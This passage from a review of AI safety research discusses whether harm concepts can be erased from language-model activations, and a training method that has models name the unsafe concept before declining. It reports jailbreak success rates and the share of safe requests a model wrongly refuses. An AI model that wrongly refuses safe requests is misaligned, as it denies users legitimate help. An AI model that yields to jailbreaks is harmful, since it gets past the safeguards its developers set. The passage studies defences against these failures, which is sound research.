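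On the Indonesian prompts, most of the drop in accuracy came from prompts about privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. Aziz and colleagues point out that these prompts are worded less directly than many requests about weapons or crime. The harms also seem less typical, and an erasure that relied on the same direction would probably miss them too.

### Naming the harm before answering

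*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can remove harmful concepts cleanly if the network represents them linearly, but not in general. The first claim rests on LEACE and the second on a theorem. According to the theorem, the smallest edit that makes the activations completely independent of the harm label replaces every activation with the overall average, which also destroys all other information.

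This claim is too strong. In the earlier example that LEACE left unchanged, women were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Deleting the second number leaves half of each group at 1 and half at −1, so no trace of gender remains. The first number is unchanged, and the average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every point with the average. In general, an edit can keep anything that is independent of harm. It is more plausible that if harmful requests are more common in chemistry than in cookery, removing every trace of harm must also remove some information about the subject, just as removing gender reduced accuracy on professions.

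Yang and colleagues' direct evidence that harm is nonlinear is a two-dimensional plot. A curved boundary in the plot separates harmless prompts from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But the plot reduces each activation from 4,096 numbers to two, so a boundary that looks curved in the plot could be flat in the full space.

Their remedy, concept concentration, trains the model to name the unsafe concept before it answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite the responses to 10,000 harmful requests so that each one reasons about the request, names what is unsafe in it, such as "evading law enforcement", and then declines. The training data also included 60,000 helpful instructions. Naming the concept is meant to bring scattered harmful requests together inside the network, so that a simpler boundary separates them from harmless ones. Fraser and Wielopolski gave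 red a fixed place during training for a similar reason, but in concept concentration nobody chooses the place.

Yang and colleagues support this with a proof about a simplified model that learns to predict both whether a request is harmful and whether to decline it. After training, the covariance between the activations and the harm label lies along the direction the model uses to predict harm. The covariance with a yes-or-no label always lies along a single direction, so the proof's contribution is identifying that direction. It doesn't rule out nonlinear traces of harmfulness elsewhere.

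The experiments are more persuasive. The table shows the average success rate of six types of jailbreak when Yang and colleagues trained small additions to the outputs of the models' attention heads.

| Training responses to harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| Reasoning first, from an earlier method | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| Reasoning and naming the unsafe concept | 10.4% | 16.9% |

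Llama's average score on mathematics and coding hardly changed (43.6% with ordinary refusals and 44.3% with concept concentration). Qwen wrongly refused 21.2% of safe requests, down from 32.8%. Most of the protection seems to come from reasoning before answering, since the earlier method achieved much of it. Naming the concept may account for the remaining difference, about seven points for Llama and two for Qwen.

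Yang and colleagues also gave every harmful request the same label, "violation of ethical guidelines". Every type of jailbreak then succeeded more often, in some cases by more than 30 percentage points. Perhaps the model handles particular harms better than harm in general, which would fit Bradley's view that harms have no common core. But a model has to examine a request to give it a specific label and can write a fixed label without doing so, which could also explain the result.

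In the rewritten responses, the step before the final answer, called "erase unsafe concepts", is where the model writes that it will decline. This step doesn't remove anything from the network, and the model can write this refusal reliably only if it still recognises the harm.
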